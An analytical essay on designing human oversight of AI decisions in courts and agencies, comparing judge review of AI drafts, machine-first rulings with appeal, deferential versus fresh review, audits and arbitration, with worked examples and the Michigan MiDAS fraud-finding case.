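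Also, much of Green's evidence concerns scores, which may be harder to review than drafts with links to their sources. A judge can check whether a cited case exists, but she can't see why a defendant scored five out of six. Links don't show what a draft leaves out, though.

Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it, and he doesn't propose to let machines decide alone. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned human oversight works, which would be the hard part for a court. The quarterly evaluations planned in Los Angeles, for example, would measure the quality of the software's work but not how many of its mistakes the judges catch.

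### Making the review work

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have the judge write down her view before she sees the draft, as in the workflow that Schlegel describes. A short note with an amount and the deciding fact would do, such as "$10,500, the text counts as writing." In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them stop and think, for example by having them choose an answer before they saw the advice. But participants liked these designs least. For a court, the main drawback is the time the judge needs to read the file before writing her note. If she relied only on the AI's summary instead, her note would repeat the summary's mistakes.

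Giving the judge two drafts, one in favor of each party, would force her to choose, and the court could vary which one she reads first. But if the software writes both drafts from the same summary, the text message will be missing from both, so this remedy helps more with one-sided reasoning than with missing facts.

A court could measure how much its judges catch by planting errors in some files, such as removing a decisive document from the summary or changing an amount, and counting how often the judge notices. Airport security services already test their staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. If judges catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 points. The system would have to keep any order that still contained a planted error from reaching the parties. Using closed cases would be safer, but judges may read a file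 differently if they know the case is closed. A court that plants only fake citations will overestimate how much its judges catch.

Time records are easy to collect and can expose the worst cases. A judge who signs 40 long orders in 20 minutes did not read them then, although she may have decided them earlier. Longer times prove less, because a file can stay open on the screen while she does something else. Faster work is also not always worse, as the law students with highlighting showed. A more useful record would show whether she opened the documents the ruling depends on, such as the builder's messages.

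Override statistics are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A judge should rarely override software that is rarely wrong, so frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that the software is in effect making the decisions, although Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign of this. A target for overrides would encourage pointless changes, much like the duty to edit every draft. An override rate also needs a baseline, as the 70% agreement in Dane County shows. A court could get one by having judges decide a random sample of cases without a draft. If judges award $8,500 far more often when a draft proposes it, the drafts are determining the outcome of some cases, however often judges override them.

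## AI decisions in the first instance with appeal to a human

A judge who has to approve every ruling spends most of her time on drafts that are right, and may still miss the ones that are wrong. A court could instead make the AI's ruling binding unless a party objects, so that a judge decides only the cases with objections. In the builder's case, software would read both sides' documents and order the homeowner to pay $10,500. If the homeowner objected within, say, 21 days, a judge would decide the case. If she did nothing, the builder could collect the money even though no person had read the file.

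The default matters most when people do nothing. If the judge falls ill for a month, a court where the judge must sign rulings drafted by AI issues none, while a court where AI makes the first decision issues as many as usual.

### Injury damages and small disputes

Vos has returned to this idea in several speeches. In his 2025 keynote, he suggested that people with injury claims might prefer to have an AI set their damages by established principles rather than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure. He thought the offer would be even more attractive if they could appeal to a human judge. The AI would need a couple of minutes, according to *What a difference a year makes* (Vos, 2025).

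AI is well suited to assessing injury damages because judges set them largely by comparison with earlier awards. *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) cites a report from Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, which recommends considering algorithms for this kind of compensation. But comparing awards is only the last step. If two doctors disagree about whether the accident caused the claimant's back pain, earlier awards won't settle it. Similarly, software could probably estimate the cost of repairing a leaking roof long before it could decide who caused the leak.

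By August 2026 he had widened his prediction. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) thought it quite likely that people would come to accept machines resolving small disputes at first instance, because it is cheaper. He pointed out that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. That shows people will accept machine decisions about online purchases, but not that the decisions are right, since a buyer who loses a $15 claim may not think it worth arguing about.

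Vos also gives reasons for caution:

- If a judicial decision is still wrong after an appeal, usually nothing can be done, since Parliament won't change the law to correct one person's damages.
- Machines may never fully reproduce human empathy and insight.
- A machine's rulings reflect what it learned up to a certain date, so the law could stop developing, especially if people lose the ability to check the machine.
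- People need much longer to understand and accept a decision than a machine needs to make it.
- Most countries have neither built the specialized models that courts would need nor tested them for reliability and bias.

He would therefore want the parties' fully informed consent, and expects courts to begin with cases where both sides agree.

The right to appeal answers some of these worries better than others. The machine's decision is no longer final, and judges could keep developing the law in the cases that reach them. But if homeowners never appeal when $2,000 is at stake, no judge may ever rule on whether a text message counts as writing, and the software's answer becomes the law in practice. Vos asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human. In 2025 he also noted that a right to appeal makes it harder to argue against letting machines make routine decisions, though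 this reasoning holds only to the extent that the appeal works.

### The argument for bringing people in only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, give the fullest argument for this arrangement. They write mainly about medicine, for example the allocation of donated kidneys, but they model their proposal on courts and think it applies widely. Their case depends on three premises:

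1. Few people appeal, so a reviewer who looks only at appeals has far less to do.
2. People whom the machine treated wrongly appeal more often than people whom it treated rightly.
3. The reviewer can tell which appeals are justified.

Suppose software makes 1,000 rulings and gets 100 wrong. If people appeal 40% of the wrong rulings and 5% of the correct ones, the judge gets 40 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If she then corrects 32 of the wrong rulings and mistakenly changes four of the correct ones, 72 wrong rulings remain. She has removed more than a quarter of the errors by reading 85 files instead of 1,000.

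Now suppose that only 5% of wrongly treated people appeal, the same rate as everyone else. The human judge then gets five justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. With the same skill, she corrects four bad rulings and overturns four good ones, so the number of bad rulings stays the same. The arrangement is worth having only if the second premise holds and wrongly treated people appeal more often than others.

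The judge also has time to consider each appeal properly. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 drafts takes about 167 hours, which is enough to spend almost two hours on each of 85 appeals. She also learns from the objection where to look. A judge who signs drafts has to notice for herself that a text message is missing from the summary, whereas on appeal the builder will tell her.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a human reviewer can consider facts that are too rare for a statistical model to include. A program that ranks kidney patients may reasonably count travel time, but a reviewer could recognize that a patient in Hawaii deserves an exception because the state is so far from the mainland. The person affected is likely to raise such facts on appeal, which can also show developers what their model leaves out.

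Their other two reasons are that people trust a process more if they have a voice in it, and that putting a human into the first decision can make it worse, because people are less consistent than algorithms and may use biased information. The bail research supports the second reason to some extent, since most judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have. But an appeal also puts a person into the decision, only later, so it needs some protection against the same problem.

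Seeing the AI's decision first may sway the judge who reviews it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people assessed a legal case before or after seeing an AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, those who made their own assessment first came closer to what the testimony supported. Seeing a correct opinion first helped in one experiment, but not significantly in a larger one. Nobody in those experiments argued that the AI was wrong, as a party who appeals will. A court could still have the judge read the file and the parties' arguments before the AI's ruling. How much she changes the ruling also depends on how much weight the law requires her to give it.

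Cohen and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence comparing ways of including humans. Most of the support for their second premise comes from a theory about ordinary courts.

### Appeals as a sorting device

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why spending money on appeals may be better than spending it on improving trials. Improving trials costs money in every case, while an appeal court hears only some. The losing party often knows whether the court made a mistake and reveals this by appealing. This is also why the parties decide whether to appeal, rather than the higher court, which knows nothing about a case until someone brings it.

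A note in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the exact condition. Let *Rc* be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the ruling was wrong, *Rn* what she can expect if it was right, and *c* the cost of appealing to her. Only people with wrong rulings will appeal if

*Rc > c > Rn*

Say the software ignores the leak and orders the homeowner to pay $12,000 instead of $10,500. If she appeals, she has an 80% chance of getting the $1,500 back, so her expected gain is $1,200. If the ruling was right, she would have perhaps a 10% chance of winning the same amount by mistake, so her expected gain would be $150. If appealing costs her $400 in time and fees, she will appeal only if the ruling was wrong.

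If an appeal costs her only $50, she will appeal either way, and the court can restore the sorting with a $200 fee. If she needs a lawyer who charges $2,000, she won't appeal, and the court would have to subsidize her. A $1,200 subsidy would lower her cost to $800, which is again between the two values.

But a fee that filters appeals well in a large dispute will block even strong appeals in a small one. If the software's mistake costs each homeowner only $300, an appeal with the same odds is worth $240, and nobody will spend $400 on it. Because software repeats its mistakes, a thousand homeowners could lose $300,000 in total without a single appeal. This is most likely to happen with small claims, which machine-first arrangements are meant for.

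Edward Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, attacked the theory itself. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge can infer from the appeal that the ruling was wrong and reverse it without reading the file. Once people realize this, everyone will appeal, and the judge can no longer infer anything from an appeal. Schwartz also doubted that a justified appeal costs much less to prepare than an unjustified one.

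Shavell answered that procedure should forbid judges to draw this inference. The civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps an error in itself, for a judge to rely on the fact that someone had appealed. That seems right for human judges, who are used to ignoring things they know. A court that used a second AI to screen appeals would have to make sure that this AI hadn't learned the inference from past outcomes.

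Real appeals separate wrong rulings from right ones less reliably than appeals in the model. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). Some of the rulings that were upheld may have been wrong, but not wrong enough for the higher court to change. Still, many people evidently appeal with little chance of winning, while others with better chances find it too expensive to appeal.

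Shavell's remedy is to let the losing party choose between a full appeal and a cheaper first look, in which the court decides only whether to hear the case. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a first look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. Someone with a 25% chance of reversal shouldn't go straight to a full appeal, because it would be worth only $62,500 on average, less than it costs. But if the first look reveals whether her chance is 10% or 90%, the court can hear only the 90% cases, and the average cost would be $38,750 for a benefit of about $42,200. In a machine-first court, a clerk could take this first look using a short form on which the homeowner writes "you ignored the leak."

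Appeals also work as a threat. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), the first decision-maker takes more care because he wants to avoid review by a higher authority. Software has no such motive, so the threat can work only on the people who build, buy or configure it, and only if they lose something when its decisions are reversed.

### Who appeals, and what the reviewer adds

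In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq disputes the second and third premises. On the second, he argues that appeals depend on money and sophistication at least as much as on whether the machine was wrong. One of his examples is the 2020 International Baccalaureate, when the exam board estimated grades partly from data because the pandemic had stopped the exams. He argues that if families could appeal individual grades, wealthier ones would do so more often. Poorer students would keep their wrong grades, and some rich students who deserved low grades might talk a human reviewer into raising them.

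Suppose software that decides invoice disputes makes 100 mistakes, 50 against builders and 50 against homeowners. Builders are in court often and appeal 80% of the mistakes that hurt them, while homeowners appeal 20%. Even if the judge decides every appeal correctly, 10 mistakes against builders and 40 against homeowners remain. The system as a whole therefore favors builders, even though the software was not biased.

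One reply is that the appeals still halved the number of mistakes, and that homeowners suffer 40 instead of 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a court cares more about the total number of mistakes or about treating both sides equally. These figures also depend on the human judge making no mistakes. If builders also appeal correct rulings and win some of those appeals, homeowners could end up worse off than with no appeals.

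On the third premise, Huq cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which he reads as showing that human review of even a simple algorithm tends to add mistakes. This objection is stronger when people appeal because they dislike the outcome, since a reviewer who overturns the decision is then merely disagreeing with the machine about the same information. It is weaker when people appeal because the machine lacked a fact. An appeal can bring in a photograph, a witness or a missing message, which lets the reviewer reach a better result without having better judgment than the machine.

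Huq would give people a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced by mandatory audits or an ombudsman rather than by individual appeals. He doesn't conclude that machines should make the final decision. His main example is an unemployment program in Michigan, for which there is also a review of decisions that nobody appealed, something researchers rarely get.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. It could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. People then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, unless they won an appeal before an administrative law judge. Although the agency was not a court, this arrangement let a machine make the first decision,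 with appeal to a human.

The agency stopped automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The last row of the table adds the state auditor's figure for appeals, from FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

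| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Made by computer alone, not appealed | 40,195 | The agency reversed 85% |
| Begun by computer and passed to staff, not appealed | 22,589 | The agency reversed 44% |
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | Judges upheld about 8% of the fraud findings they heard |

People appealed only about 7% of these findings. The agency reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

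Yet wrongly accused people were more likely to appeal than rightly accused people, as Shavell's theory predicts. If judges upheld 8% of the appealed findings, about 9% of the wrongly accused appealed and about 2% of the rightly accused did, a more than fourfold difference. This estimate is rough, because the auditor counted findings that judges dismissed, modified or sent back as not upheld, and may have covered a slightly different period. The arrangement still failed about nine in ten of the wrongly accused, because they did not appeal. The second premise therefore requires that enough wrongly treated people appeal, as well as that they appeal more often than others.

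The auditor found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Appealing to a judge could also take a long time, although the computer made its decisions quickly. The number of people waiting for a hearing, in fraud and other cases, peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

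Human involvement before the decision helped less than one might hope. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first half of the cases that staff had worked on, and attributes 72% of the reversals to the agency's practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in April and May, loses her job and claims benefits in June. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, her wages are $500 a week, so she seems to have been working in June while claiming to be unemployed. Staff who followed this method, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, would have made the same mistake as the computer, however carefully they read the file.

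In another 15% of those reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. That supports Cohen and colleagues' point about information and partly answers Huq, because a reviewer who talks to the person affected can have more information than the machine had.

The computer passed some cases to investigators and kept others, so the two groups probably differed from the start, and the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't prove that staff halved the error rate. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency's final statement, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The distinction still matters a great deal to someone facing a fourfold penalty.

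About 70% of all the unappealed fraud findings were wrong. News reports often give a higher figure of 93%, which comes from a 2016 review (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). That figure covers only the first batch of cases, in which the agency reversed 20,965 out of 22,427 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017).

Reversals on appeal gave the agency only a weak reason to improve. Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Because most people didn't appeal, a wrong finding was more likely to bring in money than to cause the agency trouble. Auditors, journalists, lawyers and a member of Congress eventually forced the review, and the agency said it was refunding more than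 $20.8 million.

MiDAS is weak evidence of how accurate a modern AI would be, because much of its error came from one bad rule and from missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import fault that meant the system often accused people without the information it needed. MiDAS does show that appeals can correctly identify wrong decisions, and overturn an alarmingly high share of the cases appealed, while still leaving most of the damage in place for years.

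### Courts that let a machine go first

Estonia has not introduced a "robot judge" for small claims, despite a widely repeated report that it has. Kaupo Kruusvee, who chairs the Tallinn Administrative Court, says that the country's courts do not use AI even to draft decisions (ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*). Judges may use it for limited tasks such as processing data.

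The other countries cited in this context also keep a judge in every case. Vos names China, Brazil and Argentina as places where AI extensively informs judges' decisions, and he notes that China's AI system for criminal sentencing leaves the decision to a person. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator and the AI trials in Los Angeles and Riverside also leave the ruling to a person.

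The closest equivalent in an established court system is probably the German payment order, which is much older than generative AI. A creditor fills in a standard form, and the court's computer can check it and produce an order to pay. The debtor has two weeks to object, which can send the dispute to an ordinary court. If she doesn't object, the creditor can ask for an enforcement order, which she has another two weeks to challenge.

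In this procedure, the machine acts first by default, but it doesn't judge anything. The court does not examine whether the debtor owes the money, and it informs her of this in the first order. In the builder's case, the order would be for the full $12,000 because he asked for that amount, and the leak would come up only if the homeowner objected.

An objection stops the order without anyone finding that it was wrong, so there is no true reversal rate. A low objection rate could mean that most debtors owe the money, which is plausible for unpaid phone bills, or that many don't understand the letter. The court's records can't show which is true, because nobody has looked at the claims.

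German payment orders show that people can tolerate a machine-first procedure in court. But the computer's order is openly a demand that the debtor can reject by ticking a box, without giving reasons. An AI ruling with five pages of findings might look much more final to the homeowner, even if the law let her cancel it just as easily. Cohen and colleagues have a similar worry about medicine, where vulnerable people may struggle to challenge a decision "presented with the air of authority."

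### Platforms and health insurers

Online platforms let software decide first on a much larger scale. The software removes a post, and the removal stands unless the user complains. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a free complaint process and forbids them from deciding complaints using software alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent settlement body, which Cohen and colleagues mention as a parallel to their proposal.

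The Act also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Like Michigan's appeals, these numbers leave out mistakes that nobody contested. People are more likely to complain about losing an account they sell from than about losing a holiday photo, so complaints overrepresent serious mistakes and persistent people. The Act sensibly has a separate requirement for indicators of how accurate the automated systems are, which a platform can estimate only by checking decisions that nobody complained about.

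A high reversal rate on a platform is also ambiguous. The software may be bad, or it may be good and users may complain mainly about its few clear mistakes. Suppose software gets 100 of 10,000 removals wrong, and 80 of the affected users complain, along with 20 whose content was correctly removed. Reviewers should then reverse the removal in 80% of the complaints, although 99% of all removals were right. In Michigan, reviewers reversed a similar share of findings because the system was wrong most of the time. The only way to tell which explanation applies is to check cases that nobody appealed.

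In the US, a patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment can usually appeal to the insurer first and then to an independent reviewer, but a reversal after three months may come too late for the treatment to help. The sickest patients are also often the least able to write an appeal. A doctor can help, and a practice that deals with refusals every week will know how. Whether a refusal is appealed may therefore depend more on how well organized the patient's doctor is than on whether the refusal was wrong.

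Insurers' appeal statistics are also difficult to use as evidence about software. A refusal may come from the software, from a doctor who follows its suggestion, or from a clerk who notices that a form is missing. Unless an insurer counts these separately, its reversal rate covers the whole process rather than the software alone.

### Finding the errors that nobody appeals

A court that lets a machine decide first could check a random sample of the rulings that nobody challenged. This would have exposed the problem in Michigan with little work. If the agency had properly investigated 100 unappealed fraud findings in the first few months, it would have found about 70 wrong, give or take nine. The reviewers would have had to contact the people involved and question the rules as well as the arithmetic. Otherwise, they would have approved the averaged wages too.

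Audits fit well with appeals, although Huq presents them as alternatives. An audit estimates how many rulings are wrong, but it doesn't get the homeowner her $1,500 back unless her file is in the sample. An appeal can get her money back, but it corrects only her case. A duty to reopen similar cases would link the two. When one builder proves on appeal that the software never counts text messages as writing, the court can search for every ruling that turned on a text message and correct them all. This is easier with software than with human judges, because the same error shows up in the same way in each ruling.

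Some errors become visible only when someone looks at many cases together. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a hospital program that used the cost of patients' care to measure how sick they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so the program recommended less help for them. No single patient could have seen this in her own result. Cohen and colleagues suggest sending similar appeals to one specialized team, which would be more likely to notice a pattern.

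They also discuss how hard it should be to appeal. Fees and penalties discourage hopeless appeals, while free "appeal assistants," like public defenders, would help people who have a good case but don't know how to make it. A fee that the court refunds to anyone who wins would be a reasonable compromise for invoice disputes, though the homeowner would still need $200 on the day she files. For small sums, it may be better to charge nothing and accept some hopeless appeals. In the example with 1,000 rulings, the 45 unjustified appeals take at most about 90 hours of the judge's time, and a quick first look would cut that considerably.

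Courts should think about the notice at least as carefully as the fee. It should say plainly that a machine made the ruling, which facts the machine relied on, and how to object. If the notice lists the documents the software used, the builder can see at once that his text message isn't among them. A court could also telephone a sample of people who didn't respond and ask whether they received the ruling and understood it. If a third say no, the court can't treat their silence as a sign that the rulings were right.

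## Fresh or deferential review on appeal

If the homeowner appeals the software's order to pay $10,500, the judge needs to know whether to review it afresh or defer to it. Courts developed both standards for reviewing human decisions, and most of the usual reasons for deference are weaker when software has decided the case from documents.

### The reasons for deference

The US Supreme Court gave the usual reasons for deferring to a trial judge's findings of fact in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a job discrimination case. The trial judge has watched the witnesses and has long experience of finding facts. A second full review uses a lot of court resources and rarely makes the result more accurate. The parties have also already put their effort into persuading one judge and shouldn't have to start again with three more on appeal.

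Appeal judges defer to trial judges partly because a trial judge watches the witnesses testify and may see, for example, a builder hesitate when a lawyer asks him about a leak. Software that reads the contract, the invoice and two written statements has no such advantage, because the appeal judge can read them too. If she also questions the parties, she will have more evidence than the software had. The Supreme Court told appeal judges to defer even to findings based on documents alone, but that rule has to rest on other reasons for deference.

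Saving effort is a good reason for an appeal judge not to redo a human judge's work. Fresh review of an AI's ruling also takes time, but it doesn't duplicate earlier human work, because it is the first human reading of the file.

The parties also need the dispute to end, whoever decides it. A court can ensure this by limiting the number of appeals. The homeowner could get one fresh review by a judge, and a higher court could then defer to that judge, so finality doesn't require the reviewing judge to defer to the software.

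Experience is a stronger reason for deference. Appeal judges usually assume that trial judges are good at finding facts, but a court can measure how good its software is. If the software is excellent at estimating repair costs and mediocre at interpreting text messages, a reviewing judge has a reason to defer to it on repair costs only.

The best argument for deferring to a machine may be its consistency. Suppose the evidence supports any deduction for the leak between $1,200 and $1,800, and the software always deducts $1,500. On fresh review, a homeowner could appeal hoping for a judge who prefers $1,800, and a builder could appeal hoping for one who prefers $1,200. Deference would keep the result from depending on which judge hears the appeal. One objection is that the law gives this choice to judges, not software. A court could answer by having its judges set the standard deduction in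 advance and then defer to software that applies it correctly.

### What deference saves and what it misses

In the earlier example, a court's software gets 100 of 1,000 rulings wrong, and a judge receives 40 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. Suppose deferential review takes her 45 minutes per appeal instead of two hours, but she corrects only the 16 most obvious errors.

| | Fresh review | Deferential review |
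|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings corrected | 32 | 16 |
| Right rulings made wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong rulings that remain | 72 | 85 |
| Judge's time | 170 hours | 64 hours |

Fresh review leaves 13 fewer wrong rulings than deferential review but takes 106 more hours, or about eight hours for each error avoided. That much time is hard to justify for a $300 billing mistake but well worth spending to correct a wrongful eviction.

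The case for fresh review weakens as the software improves. Suppose the software gets only 20 of 1,000 rulings wrong and people appeal at the same rates. The judge then receives eight justified appeals and 49 unjustified ones. With the same skill, she would correct about six errors and add about four on fresh review, or correct about three and add about one on deferential review. Either way, the court has about two fewer errors, but deferential review takes less than half the time. In this example, fresh review removes more errors only if more than one appeal in seven is justified.

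Deference also discourages appeals. If it cuts the homeowner's chance of correcting a real mistake from 80% to 40%, an appeal over $1,500 is still worth $600 to her, so she will spend $400 on it. But the value of an appeal over $700 falls from $560 to $280, so she will not appeal. Deference will deter some hopeless appeals too.

### Fresh review in name only

A judge can also defer when the law requires her to review a decision afresh. In *Informal Deference* (2013), Anderson and Menell studied the US appeals court that hears patent cases. Throughout the study period, the court was supposed to review afresh how trial judges interpreted the part of a patent that defines what the invention covers. But its reversal rate for these interpretations fell from 44% in 2004 to 16.5% in 2009. In an earlier paper, *From de novo Review to Informal Deference* (2012), Anderson and Menell considered several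 explanations and found a shift toward deference the most plausible. The fall followed a 2005 decision about how to interpret patents, which may also have lowered the rate by helping trial judges avoid mistakes.

The patent judges may have deferred on purpose. A judge who reads a machine's ruling may defer to it unintentionally, because of anchoring, or may accept it to avoid blame, as bail judges perhaps did.

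In *blind review*, the judge decides before she learns what the machine decided. US federal courts do something similar when they send a case to an arbitrator whose award the parties may reject. Federal law requires those courts to keep the award hidden, until the case is over, from any judge who might be assigned to it.

Blind review of the software's ruling could work like this:

1. A clerk gives the judge the original documents and both parties' arguments, without the software's ruling or summary.
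2. The judge writes down an amount and her main reasons.
3. The clerk shows her the ruling and the objection to it.
4. She checks whether she or the software missed anything, and then issues her own decision.

The difficulty is that an appeal usually reveals the ruling. If the builder writes "the software ignored my text message", the judge knows he lost the $2,000. But his objection also shows her where to look, so she should still see it at step 3. The court could also ask each party for a short statement of its case, so that she doesn't know who appealed.

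The reviewing judge would still know that somebody had appealed, and might infer that the ruling was wrong. A court can weaken this inference by mixing in some rulings that nobody challenged. If she disagrees with the software in 40% of the appealed cases and 10% of the unchallenged ones, the court learns that doubtful rulings are more likely to be appealed, but that many still go unchallenged.

All this takes at least as long as deciding the case from the beginning. Blind review is therefore most useful for facts and amounts, where a first answer can influence the judge without leaving a trace in her reasons. On a legal question, other judges can at least check the reasoning she publishes.

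### Reviewing only the disputed points

US federal courts reduce the work of fresh review by confining it to the points in dispute. In many cases a *magistrate judge*, whom the court's district judges appoint for a fixed term, writes a recommended ruling. The parties have 14 days to object, and a district judge decides afresh only the parts that a party objects to. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the law doesn't require the district judge to review the rest at all.

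In the invoice case, the builder could accept the software's finding on the text message and object only to the $1,500 deduction for the leak. The judge could then skip the messages and concentrate on the photographs of the roof. But this works only if people can say what they think is wrong with the ruling. A homeowner without a lawyer may write "this is unfair", and a court that required more detail would deny her a review. A safer rule would treat such an objection as covering the whole ruling.

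Karin Schwartz, the California judge who proposed the *agentic referee*, would apply a similar method to discovery disputes, in which the parties disagree about what information one side must give the other before trial. One motion can involve hundreds of separate requests. If all parties consented, an AI would get the same papers as a judge, consider each request, and propose a ruling with reasons. Both sides would see the full output, and a judge would independently decide any part that either side objected to. Her proposal is modeled on California's existing practice of letting parties agree to send a dispute to a human referee.

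Suppose a motion contains 200 requests and each takes a judge five minutes. She would need almost 17 hours to decide them all, but only 75 minutes if an AI answered them first and the parties objected to 15 of its answers. Most of the saving depends on lawyers limiting their objections. A side that wants delay could object to everything, and the judge would then have to read the AI's proposal as well as the motion. She would probably also see the AI's answer next to each objection, so the risk of anchoring remains.

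A legal duty could also remove most of the saving. California requires courts to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output that they use. Schwartz argues that testing the system beforehand, letting both sides look for errors, and giving objections a fresh review could together meet this duty. But she concedes that most of the benefit is lost if the judge must personally check the whole proposal before the parties see it.

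A federal magistrate judge's ruling on discovery usually gets deferential review, so Schwartz would give her AI less authority than federal law gives a magistrate judge. She would also keep the AI from ruling on penalties that could decide the case, and would use it only if both sides have lawyers and are roughly evenly matched. These limits make her proposal more credible, but they exclude most homeowners arguing over a roof.

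### Deference that depends on an audit

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes another approach, "deference to audit", for US government agencies. A court reviewing an agency's decision would base its deference on whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of on the agency's expertise. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. One evaluation could support many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

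A court could adapt this by deferring on any type of question where a recent audit had found very few errors. The example with 20 errors in 1,000 rulings supports the idea, but the software was wrong in 14% of the rulings that people appealed, compared with 2% of all its rulings. A judge who thinks the software is 98% accurate will therefore trust it too much in the cases that reach her.

Audits also have to be fairly large. Even if judges checked 150 rulings and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 2%. And an audit applies only to the version tested. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which an agency must go through a new process if an update in effect amends the rule the system applies. A court could return to fresh review after a major update until it had audited the new version.

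A good audit also should not count against a party who shows that the software lacked a document. If the software never received the builder's text message, its accuracy in other cases is irrelevant.

### Court-annexed arbitration

*Court-annexed arbitration* is the closest tested precedent for machine-first decisions with fresh review. The court sends smaller lawsuits to an arbitrator, usually a lawyer, whose award becomes the court's judgment unless a party asks for a new trial. If a party does, the case starts again as if the arbitrator had never ruled. These programs show how people respond to a quick first ruling that they can reject, though not how accurate a machine would be, since the arbitrators are people who hold hearings.

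*Judicial Arbitration in California* (Hensler, Lipson and Rolph, 1981), an early study of the state's program by the American research organization RAND, found that arbitration was faster than a trial and generally cheaper for the parties. In the program's first year, 13 courts sent about 24,000 cases to arbitration, but few of them seemed likely to go to trial, and RAND expected only mild relief from congestion.

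Wissler and Dauber (2007) report in *Court-Connected Arbitration in the Superior Court of Arizona* that Arizona's arbitrators got no training and earned at most $75 per day of hearings, and that most counties picked them at random. In most counties, parties requested a new trial after 17–33% of awards, though the true rate may be somewhat higher. Studies elsewhere found rates from 22% to 78%.

Few of these requests led to a trial. In four Arizona counties none did, and in another four 14–19% did. Of 100 cases that went into arbitration, perhaps 40 would end in an award, ten of those would lead to a request for a new trial, and one or two of the ten would reach trial. Most of the other eight or nine would settle.

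So a right to a completely fresh hearing doesn't have to overwhelm a court. But arbitration may not have spared the courts many trials. Wissler and Dauber found that 1% of cases subject to arbitration went to trial, the same share as for other cases. Only 39% of cases subject to arbitration settled, compared with 55% of the others, which suggests that arbitration mostly replaced settlements. This comparison is rough because the two groups differed in claim size.

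Other studies differ on whether arbitration reduces trials. The Federal Judicial Center's *Evaluation of Court-Annexed Arbitration in Three Federal District Courts* found that arbitration substantially reduced the share of cases that went to trial. *Arbitrating High-Stakes Cases* (Lind, 1990) reports a randomized experiment in North Carolina with 210 arbitrated cases and 74 comparison cases. According to Wissler and Dauber, the experiment found no difference in trial rates and no reduction in the court's estimated costs per case. With so few comparison cases, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

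*The Impact of Court-Annexed Arbitration on the Pace, Cost, and Quality of Civil Justice* (DeWitt and colleagues, 1994) reports that parties in Clark County, Nevada, requested a new trial in 25.9% of cases and that the arbitration program cut the court's civil caseload by over 40%. Judges' workload may have fallen by less, because removing a case that would have settled anyway may save a judge little work.

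A machine-first court should therefore expect to avoid fewer trials than the number of machine rulings it issues. Its main effect may be to give rulings to people who would otherwise have settled. This is good for a builder who wants a decision, but the parties would have to compare the cost of a ruling with the cost of a settlement.

In 2007, Arizona also made a party who had asked for a new trial cover the arbitrator's pay and the other side's costs, reasonable lawyers' fees and expert fees, unless the result was at least 25% better for that party than the arbitrator's award. Judges could waive this in cases of hardship.

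A rule like this can penalize someone whose appeal is right. Suppose the software ignores the leak and orders the homeowner to pay $12,000, and she appeals and gets the correct figure of $10,500. Because that is only 12.5% better, she has to pay the builder's costs. If those are $2,000, she saves $1,500 on the judgment but ends up $500 worse off overall. Some other states set the threshold as low as 10%, and some required only a better result. For small claims, requiring any real improvement is fairer, since it still deters people with no case without penalizing the homeowner for correcting a mistake.

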